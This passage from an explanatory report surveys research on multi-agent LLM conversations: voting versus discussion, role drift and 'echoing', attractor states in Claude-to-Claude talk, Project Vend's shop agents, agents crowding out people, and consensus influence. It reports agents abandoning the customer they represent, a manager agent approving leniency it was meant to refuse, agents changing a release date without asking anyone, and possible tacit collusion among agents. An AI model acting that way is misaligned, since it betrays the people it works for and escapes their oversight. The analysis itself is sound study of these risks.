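These gains may not all come from discussion, because an agent might also improve its answer by trying again alone. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a single agent with a good prompt did as well as the best discussions on most reasoning tasks. The paper also directly tests the effect of sharing. After a team of agents had failed at a task, each agent reviewed the record and voted in private on what had caused the failure. In some versions the agents read each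 other's reviews before voting, and in the fullest version they could also question each other.

The agents did best when they reviewed the record and voted without communicating. This beat a single model acting as judge in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read each other's reviews, they converged on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Questioning each other broke up that agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy, and it cost much more.

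Private votes can also be less accurate than a single agent. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 32% of the time. A vote works when most agents already have enough evidence to answer correctly. Discussion helps more when one agent has, or can find, a fact that the others lack. Groups can combine the two by having every agent commit to an answer before it sees the others'.

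The timing of a correction also matters. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* analyses a mathematical model in which some agents check claims while the rest pass them on. False claims spread before the checkers reach them. If the correction is too late or too strong, the group can swing back and forth between beliefs instead of settling on the truth.

Owners can't solve the problem only by telling agents to stick to their own answers. Hashemi and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models in which measures that made a model resist its peers' wrong answers generally made it less willing to accept their right ones. Reasoning helped models both resist wrong answers and accept right ones when they could work out the answer, but the trade-off remained on difficult science questions and simple questions of fact. The date of Marta's release is one such fact, so an agent that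 is unsure of it has to ask her.

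## How do roles and topics drift when agents talk at length?

Agents can lose track of their role even when they get every fact right. In Marta's channel, Scribe might start a thread by recording dates, pick up Planner's habit of congratulating the team, and end up setting deadlines itself, although its instructions cover only taking notes. Researchers have seen topics, tone and roles change like this in long conversations between agents.

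### How a small tendency grows

When two agents talk, each one's context window fills with the other's messages. A warm message makes a warm reply more likely, and that reply makes the first agent's next message warmer too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, credit the blogger Scott Alexander with one version of this explanation, in which each model sends back a slightly stronger form of its partner's tendencies. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares the process to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which usually end in caricature.

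Suppose each message contains one unit of enthusiasm from the model's training, plus 90% of the enthusiasm in the message it answers. The first message has 1 unit, the second 1.9 and the third 2.71. The level keeps rising, though more and more slowly, towards

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

and passes half of that with the seventh message. If the agents copy 95% instead of 90%, the limit doubles to 20. A partner that always wrote flatly would keep the agent at 1 unit forever.

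Nobody has measured these percentages, and real conversations vary in many ways besides enthusiasm. But the calculation shows how a tendency too weak to notice in one reply can dominate a long exchange, and why conversations that start differently can end the same way. Researchers call such an end state an attractor.

### Customer agents that talk like sellers

A change of tone may do no harm, but an agent that negotiates for someone has to stay on that person's side. An agent is echoing when it abandons its assigned role and mirrors the agent it is talking to. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce studied this in over 2,500 conversations between two agents. In most of them, one agent tried to buy a hotel room, a car or business supplies, and the other tried to sell it. The study paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three of the seller, making 66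 configurations. Each agent had its own instructions and tools and saw nothing of the other except its messages.

In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Echoing occurred in 5 to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations across the three kinds of sale, while OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed between 2 and 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, possibly because training data contains more examples of models working for a business.

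To identify echoing, the researchers gave GPT-4o each full conversation and asked whether an agent had abandoned its role, which agent, and which message first showed it. They also reviewed 150 conversations by hand, half with echoing and half without, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them. That is accurate enough to separate Gemini 2.5 Flash from GPT-5, but the lowest rates are less reliable, because a judge that is wrong in about one case in eleven could badly misestimate a rate of 5%.

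Ordinary measures of success would miss the problem. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those. An owner who checked whether the agent had booked a room would see a success, even if the agent had stopped looking for a good price.

Echoing first appeared at turn 7.6 on average. Reasoning models echoed only slightly less often than other models (32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7%), and the amount of reasoning made no difference. Explicit instructions helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed at high rates even when its prompt included the instruction that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue.

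Requiring agents to state their role on every turn worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. The agent filled in one field with a short description of its role and another with its message, and the software passed on only the message. This may work because the model has just written down its own role when it begins the message, so the other agent's words are no longer the most recent text. However, the researchers tried it only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They left out Gemini 2.5 for technical reasons, so comparing the 9% with the overall average of about a third exaggerates the benefit. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

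Echoing was rarer in consultations between a doctor agent and a patient agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues found it only with GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15 to 18%) and the smaller of two Llama models (30%). They suggest that the doctor's clear authority may help the agents keep to their roles. Scribe and Planner are colleagues with overlapping jobs, so their roles are probably easier to confuse than the doctor's and patient's. The overlap also makes it harder to tell when one of them has stepped outside its role.

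### Claude talking to Claude

Without a task, agents can drift much further. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a May 2025 report on how the models behaved in testing, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were told little more than that they were free to do what they liked. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages.

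Anthropic counted words in 200 such conversations. "Consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. A single conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls spending a "surreal night" with the transcripts and being startled by how closely they all followed the same course.

Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. Giving Opus 4 a specific task or role made the state less common, but in automated tests with such assignments, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions still reached it within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began with a plan for a criminal network and ended with short lines of Buddhist verse.

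When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, once they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, and they rarely reached the spiritual stage. Much of the strangest material therefore came from conversations that the software kept open after the models would have ended them.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The spiritual ending had disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the conversations still ran down:

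| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The topics also changed. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Some pairs invented a small project to work on together and typically dropped it within a few turns.

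Models from other companies drift in other directions. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes informal tests with five opening prompts and 30 turns each. Two copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and then refining them. When the opening prompt was about climbing, they began with ordinary advice and ended by repeating one line about how gyms grade their routes. A system prompt that banned frameworks, version numbers and checklists delayed this, but by turn 22 the copies had built a decision procedure. The conversation stayed on its subject only when the tester combined the ban with the climbing prompt, and even then it became very technical.

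The same tests included OLMo, an open model with saved copies from different stages of training. The finished versions had no consistent end state, but in copies saved late in one early training stage, every conversation ended in word-for-word repetition. How a conversation ends therefore depends on how developers trained the model, so owners can't assume a new version will drift in the same direction as the old one.

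### When the two agents are different models

Agents in a shared space often run on different models, which might steer a conversation in different directions. To study this, Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. They compared debates between two copies of one model with debates between different models. To measure drift, they converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content and style had similar lists.

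Debates between copies of the same model ended in a region typical of that model, even when the researchers removed the assigned sides. Different models usually moved towards each other. On average, their last messages were 23.6% closer together than the last messages from each model's debates with itself. Results ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

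Some models were also influenced more than others. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way from its own usual end state towards its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. The GPT-4.1 nano figure comes from a single pairing with GPT-4o mini, a closely related model. Both percentages may overstate the partner's influence, because even two debates under identical conditions would end somewhat differently. Most models moved at least as far in directions unrelated to their partner's usual end state, so a mixed conversation is not simply a blend of two styles.

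Another model rated the messages for habits such as flattery and commenting on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than the others did, and its partners began to do the same. Anthropic independently found that Haiku made the conversation its main subject in half of its talks with itself. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite drew more flattery from their partners.

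The agents did not always keep to their assigned sides. Ko and Geiping had each agent fill in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to drift towards neutrality, and in some debates a GPT agent that was supposed to oppose a proposal came to favour it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. A team that adds a second vendor's model to get an independent view may therefore find that view becoming less independent as the discussion goes on.

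### The shopkeeper and its manager

Agents with real work to do also drift. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop it from giving away stock. The two agents discussed business in their own Slack channel.

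Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, Seymour Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius confirms it with a list of "ultimate completion metrics". The agents still use business terms, but they report $527 in revenue and an "infinite" sales pipeline. Each agent praises the other's last message in stronger terms, much as in the calculation with units of enthusiasm.

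The manager also drifted from its role, which was to be strict. It approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A third agent, which made T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

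More forceful instructions eventually stopped the nightly talks. Anthropic does not say how many nights they went on or what the new instructions were. Still, the talks happened in a working business, in a channel set up for agents, at hours when nobody was watching.

### Act I

Act I, a 2024 project on the chat service Discord, brought several language models together with a small group of people who enjoyed exploring them. According to Manifund's *Act I*, a fundraising page by the organiser, who goes by ampdot, three or four people typically took part on a given day, for several hours and in several threads. Agents and people could speak whenever they liked, and the organiser says the agents never ran in loops unattended.

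Habits spread between agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a request, other agents began refusing too, although some that had watched and discussed the refusals became more resistant to them. Gemini picked up the manner of base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Several agents running on Claude Opus began to speak as a single collective, although they had different names and instructions and nobody had told them they shared a model.

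Agents sometimes helped one another recover. Llama 405B tended to lapse into apparently random text. Once, an agent playing the nineteenth-century scientist François Arago called in Claude Opus, which brought Llama back to coherent conversation. Llama had recovered by itself at other times, so it might have recovered here without help.

During a personal dispute, ampdot and another member, janus, marked their messages as "out of context", a label they had first used to steer Claude. This took them outside the scene everyone was playing, and they settled the dispute quickly.

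These stories show what can happen, but not how often. The organiser chose them for a fundraising appeal and gave no count of the times an agent's intervention failed or made things worse. The members had come to see unusual behavior and ran some agents without the usual assistant training, so an office channel could easily be calmer. Without a comparison to the same agents left alone, the stories also can't show that the people made a difference.

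### Does a person's presence stop the drift?

Shekkizhar and colleagues say that a person would typically correct an agent that began to echo. This is plausible, since a customer would object if their own agent started selling to them, but the study included no conversations with people, so it did not test this. Ko and Geiping's debates included no people either.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4 allow an indirect comparison between conversations with and without people. Two copies with no task usually reached spiritual themes, but only about 13% of the automated tests with a task or role did. When Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model, only 0.71% contained signs of extreme happiness or joy of any kind. The differences are large, but people also bring tasks and probably stop sooner than a test that runs for 30 or 50 turns. We therefore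 can't separate the effect of a person from the effects of a task and a shorter conversation.

A conversation can drift even with a user present if the user contributes nothing new. In another of Anthropic's tests, the user sent only the word "hi", over and over. After about seven confused replies, Claude Mythos Preview began telling stories or fun facts, made them more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and finally replied with only an emoji or a "hi". Having a model imitate a person did little to prevent drift either. In the Alignment Forum tests, one copy of Grok played a bored office worker who wanted help with a spreadsheet, and the two copies were soon writing in capitals about fantasy football and video games.

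New material may keep a conversation on course. The post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* observes that two models usually fall into repetitive and increasingly grandiose talk when they have no particular instructions and nothing introduces variety. A person supplies variety by asking a question or raising an objection, but a test result or a new customer order might do the same. People can also push a conversation off course. Ko and Geiping cite research in which models drifted from their usual assistant character, particularly when they discussed themselves or talked to vulnerable users.

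A clear objection from a person can stop agents at once. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Nobody has tested how often people would need to speak up to prevent slower changes of tone or role, which give them no single message to object to. An experiment could give the same agents the same task and vary only how often a person writes. In a busy channel, how often a person needs to write may also depend on how many messages the agents write between that person's messages.

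## Do agents crowd people out?

On the morning of Marta's question, agents wrote four of the channel's five messages and moved a release date without asking anyone. Agents crowd people out when their presence reduces people's share of the conversation or of the influence on its result. One can happen without the other. Marta, Joel and Priya could write as much as ever and still get a date that Planner chose, or write very little and get the date they wanted.

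People's share of the messages falls as soon as an agent writes anything, so a lower share doesn't by itself show that people are talking less. In the channel with five agents and a reply number of 0.8, people write one message in six even if they write as many as before the agents came. The loss is greater if people write less than before or stop answering each other. To tell whether either happens, researchers have to compare groups with agents to similar groups without them.

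### Nine threads about Thanksgiving

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) made such a comparison in *AI-human hybrid conversations*. In November 2026 they invited students on a large American marketing course to discuss Thanksgiving memories on an online forum over four days, and 221 took part. The software put each student in whichever of nine threads had the fewest participants, and every student had to post at least once.

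Three threads had no agents. Another three each had four "generic" agents with no assigned character. The last three each had four "persona" agents, each with an age, a gender and a writing style modelled on Reddit users. After every two student comments, the software picked one agent at random and gave it a chance to write. The agents had ordinary display names and no AI label, though the researchers had told every student that agents might take part.

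| | No agents | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to agents, per student | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Students who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity between students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
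| "Felt heard" (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The agents wrote about a third of the comments in their threads, but students in those threads still posted at least as many comments as students without agents, and their comments were about as long.

Students replied to each other about a quarter less in the threads with generic agents. That amounts to roughly nine fewer replies across three threads in four days, and one lively thread could account for the difference. Chakraborty and colleagues report this difference without testing it statistically.

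The agents' habits suggest why it might be real. Generic agents asked a question in 68% of their comments, compared with 54% for persona agents. When one student wrote that the family dog had eaten the holiday meal, a generic agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner, and the student came back to continue the story. Questions invite replies to the agent that asked them, and students replied to 31% of the generic agents' comments, compared with 24% of the persona agents'.

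Persona agents told stories of their own more often than generic agents did, and used words such as "I" and "my" in 94% of their comments, compared with 7%. As a result, students directed more of their replies to each other, but any Thanksgiving memories the agents shared were invented. Students were poor at telling whether an AI had taken part. After the discussion, 61% of those in threads without agents believed one had, almost the same as the 64 to 66% in threads with agents.

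### Were the conversations better?

Far fewer students went unanswered when agents were present, mostly because the agents replied to 67 to 71% of the students in their threads. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and that nobody in the threads without agents got a reply that fast. They conclude that quick replies keep people in a discussion. However, about the same share of students posted a second time with and without agents, so the quick replies cannot have kept many students who would otherwise have left.

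The similarity scores in the table show that students' posts had less in common when agents were present. Without agents, students wrote mainly about common themes such as football and Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends. With agents, they also brought up games, films and other holidays.

The agents did not achieve this by being varied themselves. In a separate simulation, agents continued 120 real Reddit threads, and their comments were much more alike (0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for persona agents) than people's comments in the original threads (0.23). Perhaps people give different answers even to a predictable question, because each person draws on their own life.

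Three threads of each kind are too few to rule out chance, but a larger experiment points the same way. In the second study of *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), which had 2,611 participants, small groups spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot added arguments that the group had missed. The range of arguments widened even when the bot identified itself as AI. The bot posted only three messages, so it left nearly all of the conversation to people.

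Students in the Thanksgiving threads did not report a worse experience with agents. Those with generic agents felt more heard, and most other ratings did not differ significantly. Students with persona agents were slightly less willing to take part again (3.6 out of 7, compared with 4.0 without agents), but with groups this size, the difference could easily be chance.

### Easier to ask the agent

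Students in a live ethics discussion turned to the agents much more. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 science and engineering students in South Korea, in 15 groups of three. Each group was joined by three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which spoke as a social welfare student concerned with care, a philosophy student concerned with duty and an engineering student concerned with what was practical. A fourth agent kept time, handed out turns and summarised. Each group spent about an hour discussing a smart lens with a tiny camera that records its wearer's memories. The students knew which participants were agents.

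Students addressed 59 of their 74 questions, or 80%, to agents. Each student could question three agents or two other students, so 60% would have gone to agents if the students had chosen at random. The difference was statistically significant in a comparison of whole groups. The other 15 questions went from one student to another, an average of only one per group in an hour.

In interviews, the students said that asking another person a follow-up question might seem confrontational and harm the relationship, whereas an agent had no feelings to hurt. Yet they rated their fellow students above all three agents for contribution, variety of ideas and influence on their thinking. One student said that asking an agent gave them only about 80% of the answer they wanted. Others complained that the agents agreed with nearly everything, so a student who raised a doubt with an agent instead of a person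 was less likely to hear a good objection.

The students said they talked to each other less because of the agents, but the study had no groups without agents for comparison. Seo and colleagues explain that removing the agents would have halved the size of each group, and that replacing them with people would have raised the question of how talkative the agents should be for a fair comparison. The 60% benchmark is also valid only if all members are equally worth questioning. If the agents contributed more than 60% of the ideas, students would have had more reason to question them.

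Students did not always mind speaking less. The discussion continued without them, so they felt no need to fill silences and could use the time to work out what they thought. In an ordinary meeting, people speaking less might suggest that the agents had crowded them out.

The students who complained most about the volume of text had tested an earlier version. In those pilot sessions, the agents posted large amounts at once, which made people uncomfortable, and long messages were tiring to read. The researchers then limited messages to 150 characters and added pauses. They first based the pauses on a human typing speed of 60 words a minute, but testers found this too slow, so the researchers switched to a reading speed of 150 words a minute. Even then, one student in the main study said that the agents' messages went by too quickly to take in and that only the summaries made it possible to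 keep up.

### Why the two studies differ

On the Thanksgiving forum, a comment from an agent did not stop anyone else from posting, and nearly two thirds of students got no reply when left to themselves. In the ethics discussion, the facilitator usually gave the floor to one speaker at a time, allowed one answer to each question and moved on after 10 to 15 minutes, so every turn an agent took used up time that a student could have had.

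The ethics students knew which participants were agents, so they could also choose to ask an agent when asking a person would be more awkward. Students on the forum could not tell who was an agent, and they had less reason to care, since a question about someone's turkey is unlikely to offend. The forum also limited agents to at most one comment for every two from people, whereas in the ethics groups agents made up half of the discussants no matter how little the students said.

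Despite these differences, the studies agree that people give some of their attention to agents that ask questions and are easy to talk to. This happened in the ethics groups and perhaps in the threads with generic agents. An office channel combines features of both. Nobody in Marta's channel has to wait for a turn, but everyone knows that Planner is an agent. Joel may find it easier to ask Planner why the schedule slipped than to ask Priya.

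### Whose messages rose?

The 28.8% rise in messages in Xiaohongshu's group chats is hard to interpret because Meng and colleagues do not say who wrote the extra messages. They also do not report how many groups they compared or for how long. The comparison may have been shorter than the 350-day deployment.

Knowing the agents' share of messages would settle whether people wrote more than before. If people wrote exactly as much, agents must have written 28.8 of every 128.8 messages, or about 22%. If the agents' share was higher than that, people wrote less, and if it was lower, people wrote more.

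Some other results suggest that people became more active. Members created 6.3% more new groups, and the number of different users who viewed messages rose by 11.1%. Members also have to write something to call these agents, but they might otherwise have written to a friend. A rise in people's messages would therefore not show that they talked to each other more.

### Forty rounds with one shape

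To measure influence, researchers need a result whose origins they can trace. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a group gradually settles on a description of a tangram, a figure made from simple geometric pieces. The figure was ambiguous enough that one player might see an animal and another a seated person.

Each session had 24 players and lasted 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired the players at random, and each wrote one English sentence about the same figure without seeing the partner's. Both then saw the two sentences and a similarity score. The people, who were students at Chinese universities, earned more money for higher scores, and the agents had instructions to maximise their own points. Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were, if any.

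The researchers varied the agent share, the fraction of a group's members that are AI agents, from zero to 75%. They measured agreement as the average similarity between players' descriptions in the last round. The table also gives the average number of rounds a person would spend with an agent, given the random pairing.

| Agent share | People and agents | Rounds with an agent | Agreement | Change from no agents |
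|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 5 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 14 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 21 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 31 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Agreement rose with a few agents, fell sharply with more, and recovered when agents were the large majority. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. With three agents in the group, the agents appeared to move towards people's way of describing the figure more than people moved towards theirs, although three agents are too few to be sure. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people adapted more than the agents did. In the middle of the range, neither side adapted enough for the group to agree, and at 75% agents, people largely adopted the agents' way of describing the figure.

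The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents reached similar levels of agreement but on very different descriptions. Players in the 12.5% groups described a scene, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those in the 75% groups listed parts, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The average score for how far a description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05, and mentions of action disappeared. Chen and colleagues argue that lists of parts are harder for newcomers to pick up, which fits earlier research on how people name shapes, but they did not test this with newcomers.

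### What the 60.7% measures

In a group of eight agents and sixteen people, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a score of 60.7% for their contribution to the final words. The score already adjusts for the size of each side, so it doesn't mean that the agents supplied more words than the people.

The researchers took every word that survived through the last five rounds and went back to the first three rounds in which it was used. If agents used it a times and people used it h times in those rounds, and the agent share is s, the word's score is

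(a / s) / ( a / s + h / (1 − s) )

A word scores 50% if agents and people adopted it equally often relative to their numbers, whatever the share of agents. The final figure is the average score of all the surviving words, with common words weighted more heavily.

A score of 60.7% means that each agent used a typical surviving word about 1.5 times as often as each person did in those early rounds. Each agent therefore had more influence than each person, but there were twice as many people as agents, so agents accounted for only about 44% of the early uses.

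Agents had less influence over ideas than over wording. The researchers used software to cluster descriptions that mentioned similar objects, features and actions, then scored each cluster like a word. When agents made up a third of the group, their score for ideas was about 36%, based on the ratio the paper reports between the two scores. A score below 50% means that each agent shaped the group's ideas less than each person did, though each agent still shaped the wording more. When agents made up half the group, each agent shaped the ideas more than each person did, and when they made up 75%, their score for ideas reached 100%.

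A team might therefore notice agents' phrases in its own writing well before the agents have much effect on what its members think. This order may not hold everywhere, but teams can watch for it.

### A common start and steady wording

The agents could pull the group towards their descriptions partly because those descriptions were similar from the start. Before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, two agents' descriptions were on average far more alike than two people's. All the agents in a session were copies of one model, so their descriptions overlapped for the same reason that identical reviewers miss the same fault.

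Starting with the same description can help a minority. Suppose eight agents all begin by calling the figure an arrangement of triangles, while sixteen people start with eight other descriptions, two people to each. The agents' description is four times as common as any other, even though people make up two thirds of the players. A person who wants to match as many future partners as possible does best to adopt it. The agents don't need to persuade anyone or coordinate.

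Agents also changed their wording less than people did. In the first 20 rounds, people shifted theirs towards their partners' more than agents did. Both became steadier in the second half.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this steadiness mattered by giving the agents different instructions in new groups that were one-third agents. In one group, they told the agents to imitate their partners. Agreement did not change significantly, but the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on words, fell by 43%. In another, they told the agents to keep to their own wording. Agreement was even lower than with ordinary agents, by 9.6%, and the agents' relative influence on ideas more than doubled.

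Stubborn agents therefore seem to gain influence but reduce the group's agreement. But the measure is a ratio, so it can also rise because the agents' words caught on less. Ordinary agents fell between the two extremes. They adapted enough early on for people to take up their words, then held their position.

The researchers also replaced the agents' model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with a version that has less than a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Agreement went back up from 0.534 to 0.725, and the agents' relative influence on ideas fell by 23%. The smaller model's descriptions were inconsistent from round to round, so people converged on each other's descriptions instead. If this holds more widely, upgrading the agents in a channel could increase their influence even if nobody adds an agent or changes an instruction.

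### Agreement that people liked less

After the game, players said how much they agreed with their group's final description. Players in the group with 75% agents had converged on a description, but they agreed with it significantly less than players in the group with 12.5% agents agreed with theirs. They were also more likely to think that AI had led the group, although this difference could be due to chance.

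The researchers also showed each player nine exchanges from their own game and asked whether the partner was a person or an AI, and how willing the player would be to adopt the partner's sentence. When agents made up 50% or less of the group, players were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. At 75%, this pattern reversed. Players were also more willing to adopt sentences that were close to what the whole group was writing. Chen and colleagues conclude that people resist AI wording at first but accept it once it has become the norm.

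This is plausible, but the answers record players' guesses about their partners. Disliking a sentence may have led a player to guess that an AI wrote it. The reversal also depends on the six people in a single group.

Chen and colleagues use the three ranges to recommend a low agent share where people should stay in charge of a shared decision, and to suggest that a middling share could help a brainstorming group avoid agreeing too early. There is too little evidence to set such thresholds. The study had 127 people in all, but each agent share had only one session, with one figure and one family of models. The statistical tests can therefore only draw on differences within sessions, and can't show how much a second group with the same number of agents would have differed.

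The results could have differed a lot in another session. When Hashemi and colleagues ran the same song market several times with identical models, different songs became hits. A tangram group that happens to settle early on "rabbit" may agree far more than one that splits between two images, whether or not it contains agents. The drop at a one-third share is probably more than noise, because it is large and the new instructions changed it in ways that make sense. But the drop was smaller at 50%, and only repeated sessions could show whether a third is the worst share.

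The game also rewarded players only for matching each other. Half of the six members of Marta's channel are agents, but she knows when the release should happen and has a reason to object to the wrong date. People should be harder to sway when they have their own knowledge and something to lose.

### Three agents against one person

In the tangram game, players met one partner at a time and nobody argued, but agents in a chat can openly take the same side against a person. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025) describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents agreed with each person on one topic and disagreed on the other. Participants always knew they were talking to machines.

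When the agents disagreed with a person, three agents changed the person's view more than one did. Five had less effect than three, and some people moved further from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with a person, having more of them strengthened the person's view, and five did not have the opposite effect.

The agents made the same arguments however many of them there were, so the second and third agents gave people no new reason to change their minds. People still changed their minds more when there were more agents. The problem with correlated errors therefore extends to people, who can give extra weight to agreement among agents even when it adds no evidence.

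The share of people who reported feeling pushed to fit in also rose with the number of agents, from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. Some said they felt "ganged up on". If the researchers divided the 94 people evenly, these percentages represent about one, four and six people, so the upward trend is more informative than the exact figures. The researchers attribute the weaker effect of five agents to reactance, the tendency to push back when one's freedom to decide seems threatened.

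This may also explain why people in the tangram game gave way to eighteen agents while people in Singapore resisted five. Someone facing five machines that openly oppose them can see the pressure and reject it. Tangram players saw one harmless sentence at a time, from a partner who might have been human, and they earned money by going along.

One agent can also post under several names, so a conversation may include fewer agents than it appears to.

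### Saying what the room says

A person who goes along with agents in a chat may not have changed their mind. Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University studied what people were willing to say in front of AI coworkers, and published the results in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in June 2026. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), the researchers asked 360 Americans to imagine that they had just started a new job and three colleagues had invited them to an informal group chat.

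The participants knew that their colleagues were agents. In some chats, all three agents took liberal positions, and in others all three took conservative ones. One agent would raise a subject, give an opinion and ask the participant for theirs. The group discussed gun ownership, immigration, abortion, compulsory vaccination for children and teaching about gender in primary schools, with five rounds of messages on each. A language model then rated the participants' expressed opinions from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

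Participants in conservative chats averaged +0.21 and those in liberal chats averaged −0.56, a gap of 0.77 points, or nearly a fifth of the scale. Mitsui and Kawamura assigned people to chats at random, so differences in the participants' own politics are unlikely to explain the gap.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked participants about their own politics beforehand and took the answers into account. The gap narrowed to half a point, with averages of +0.12 and −0.38. The chat's political leaning explained 4% of the variation in what people said, while their own politics explained 22%. People therefore still expressed most of their own views, even when every colleague disagreed with them.

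The gap shows how far apart the two kinds of chat were, but not how far either one moved people from what they would have written alone. Every chat had three agents, so the experiment can't show whether one would have been enough. It also measured what people wrote. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) points out that this may differ from what they privately believe.

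When a team keeps its decisions in a channel, what people write there can matter more than what they privately think. If Planner, Scribe and Tester all say that Monday suits the release better, Priya may write "fine with me" even if she still thinks Thursday was possible. Joel, reading the channel later, would see that she had approved the new date.

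## Can agents act in concert without agreeing to?

When Planner, Scribe and Tester all recommend Monday, Priya can't tell from their messages why they match. Four explanations would look the same to her:

- The agents made an explicit agreement, telling each other beforehand what they would recommend.
- They are colluding tacitly. Tacit collusion is coordination that harms outsiders and that the participants reach without any explicit agreement, usually because each expects the others to retaliate if it breaks ranks.
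- They are following a convention, an arbitrary choice that each member sticks to because the others do, like driving on the left.
- They are copies of one model, and each would have recommended Monday without seeing the others' messages.

The agents' messages may reveal an explicit agreement. To tell the other explanations apart, a researcher can hide the agents from each other, make one of them break the pattern, or start again with a new group.

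| Explanation | If agents can't see each other | If one agent breaks the pattern | If a new group starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Pattern may survive if they agreed beforehand | Others may object or retaliate | Depends on what the agents agree |
| Tacit collusion | Pattern breaks down, because nobody can detect a cheat | Others retaliate | A similar pattern returns |
| Convention | No common choice forms | Others carry on, and the odd one out fails to match | The group may settle on something else |
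| Identical behavior | Pattern continues | Others carry on | The same pattern returns |

Real groups can mix these. For example, copies of one model may settle on a convention more easily because they start with similar ideas.

### Why a seller might not undercut

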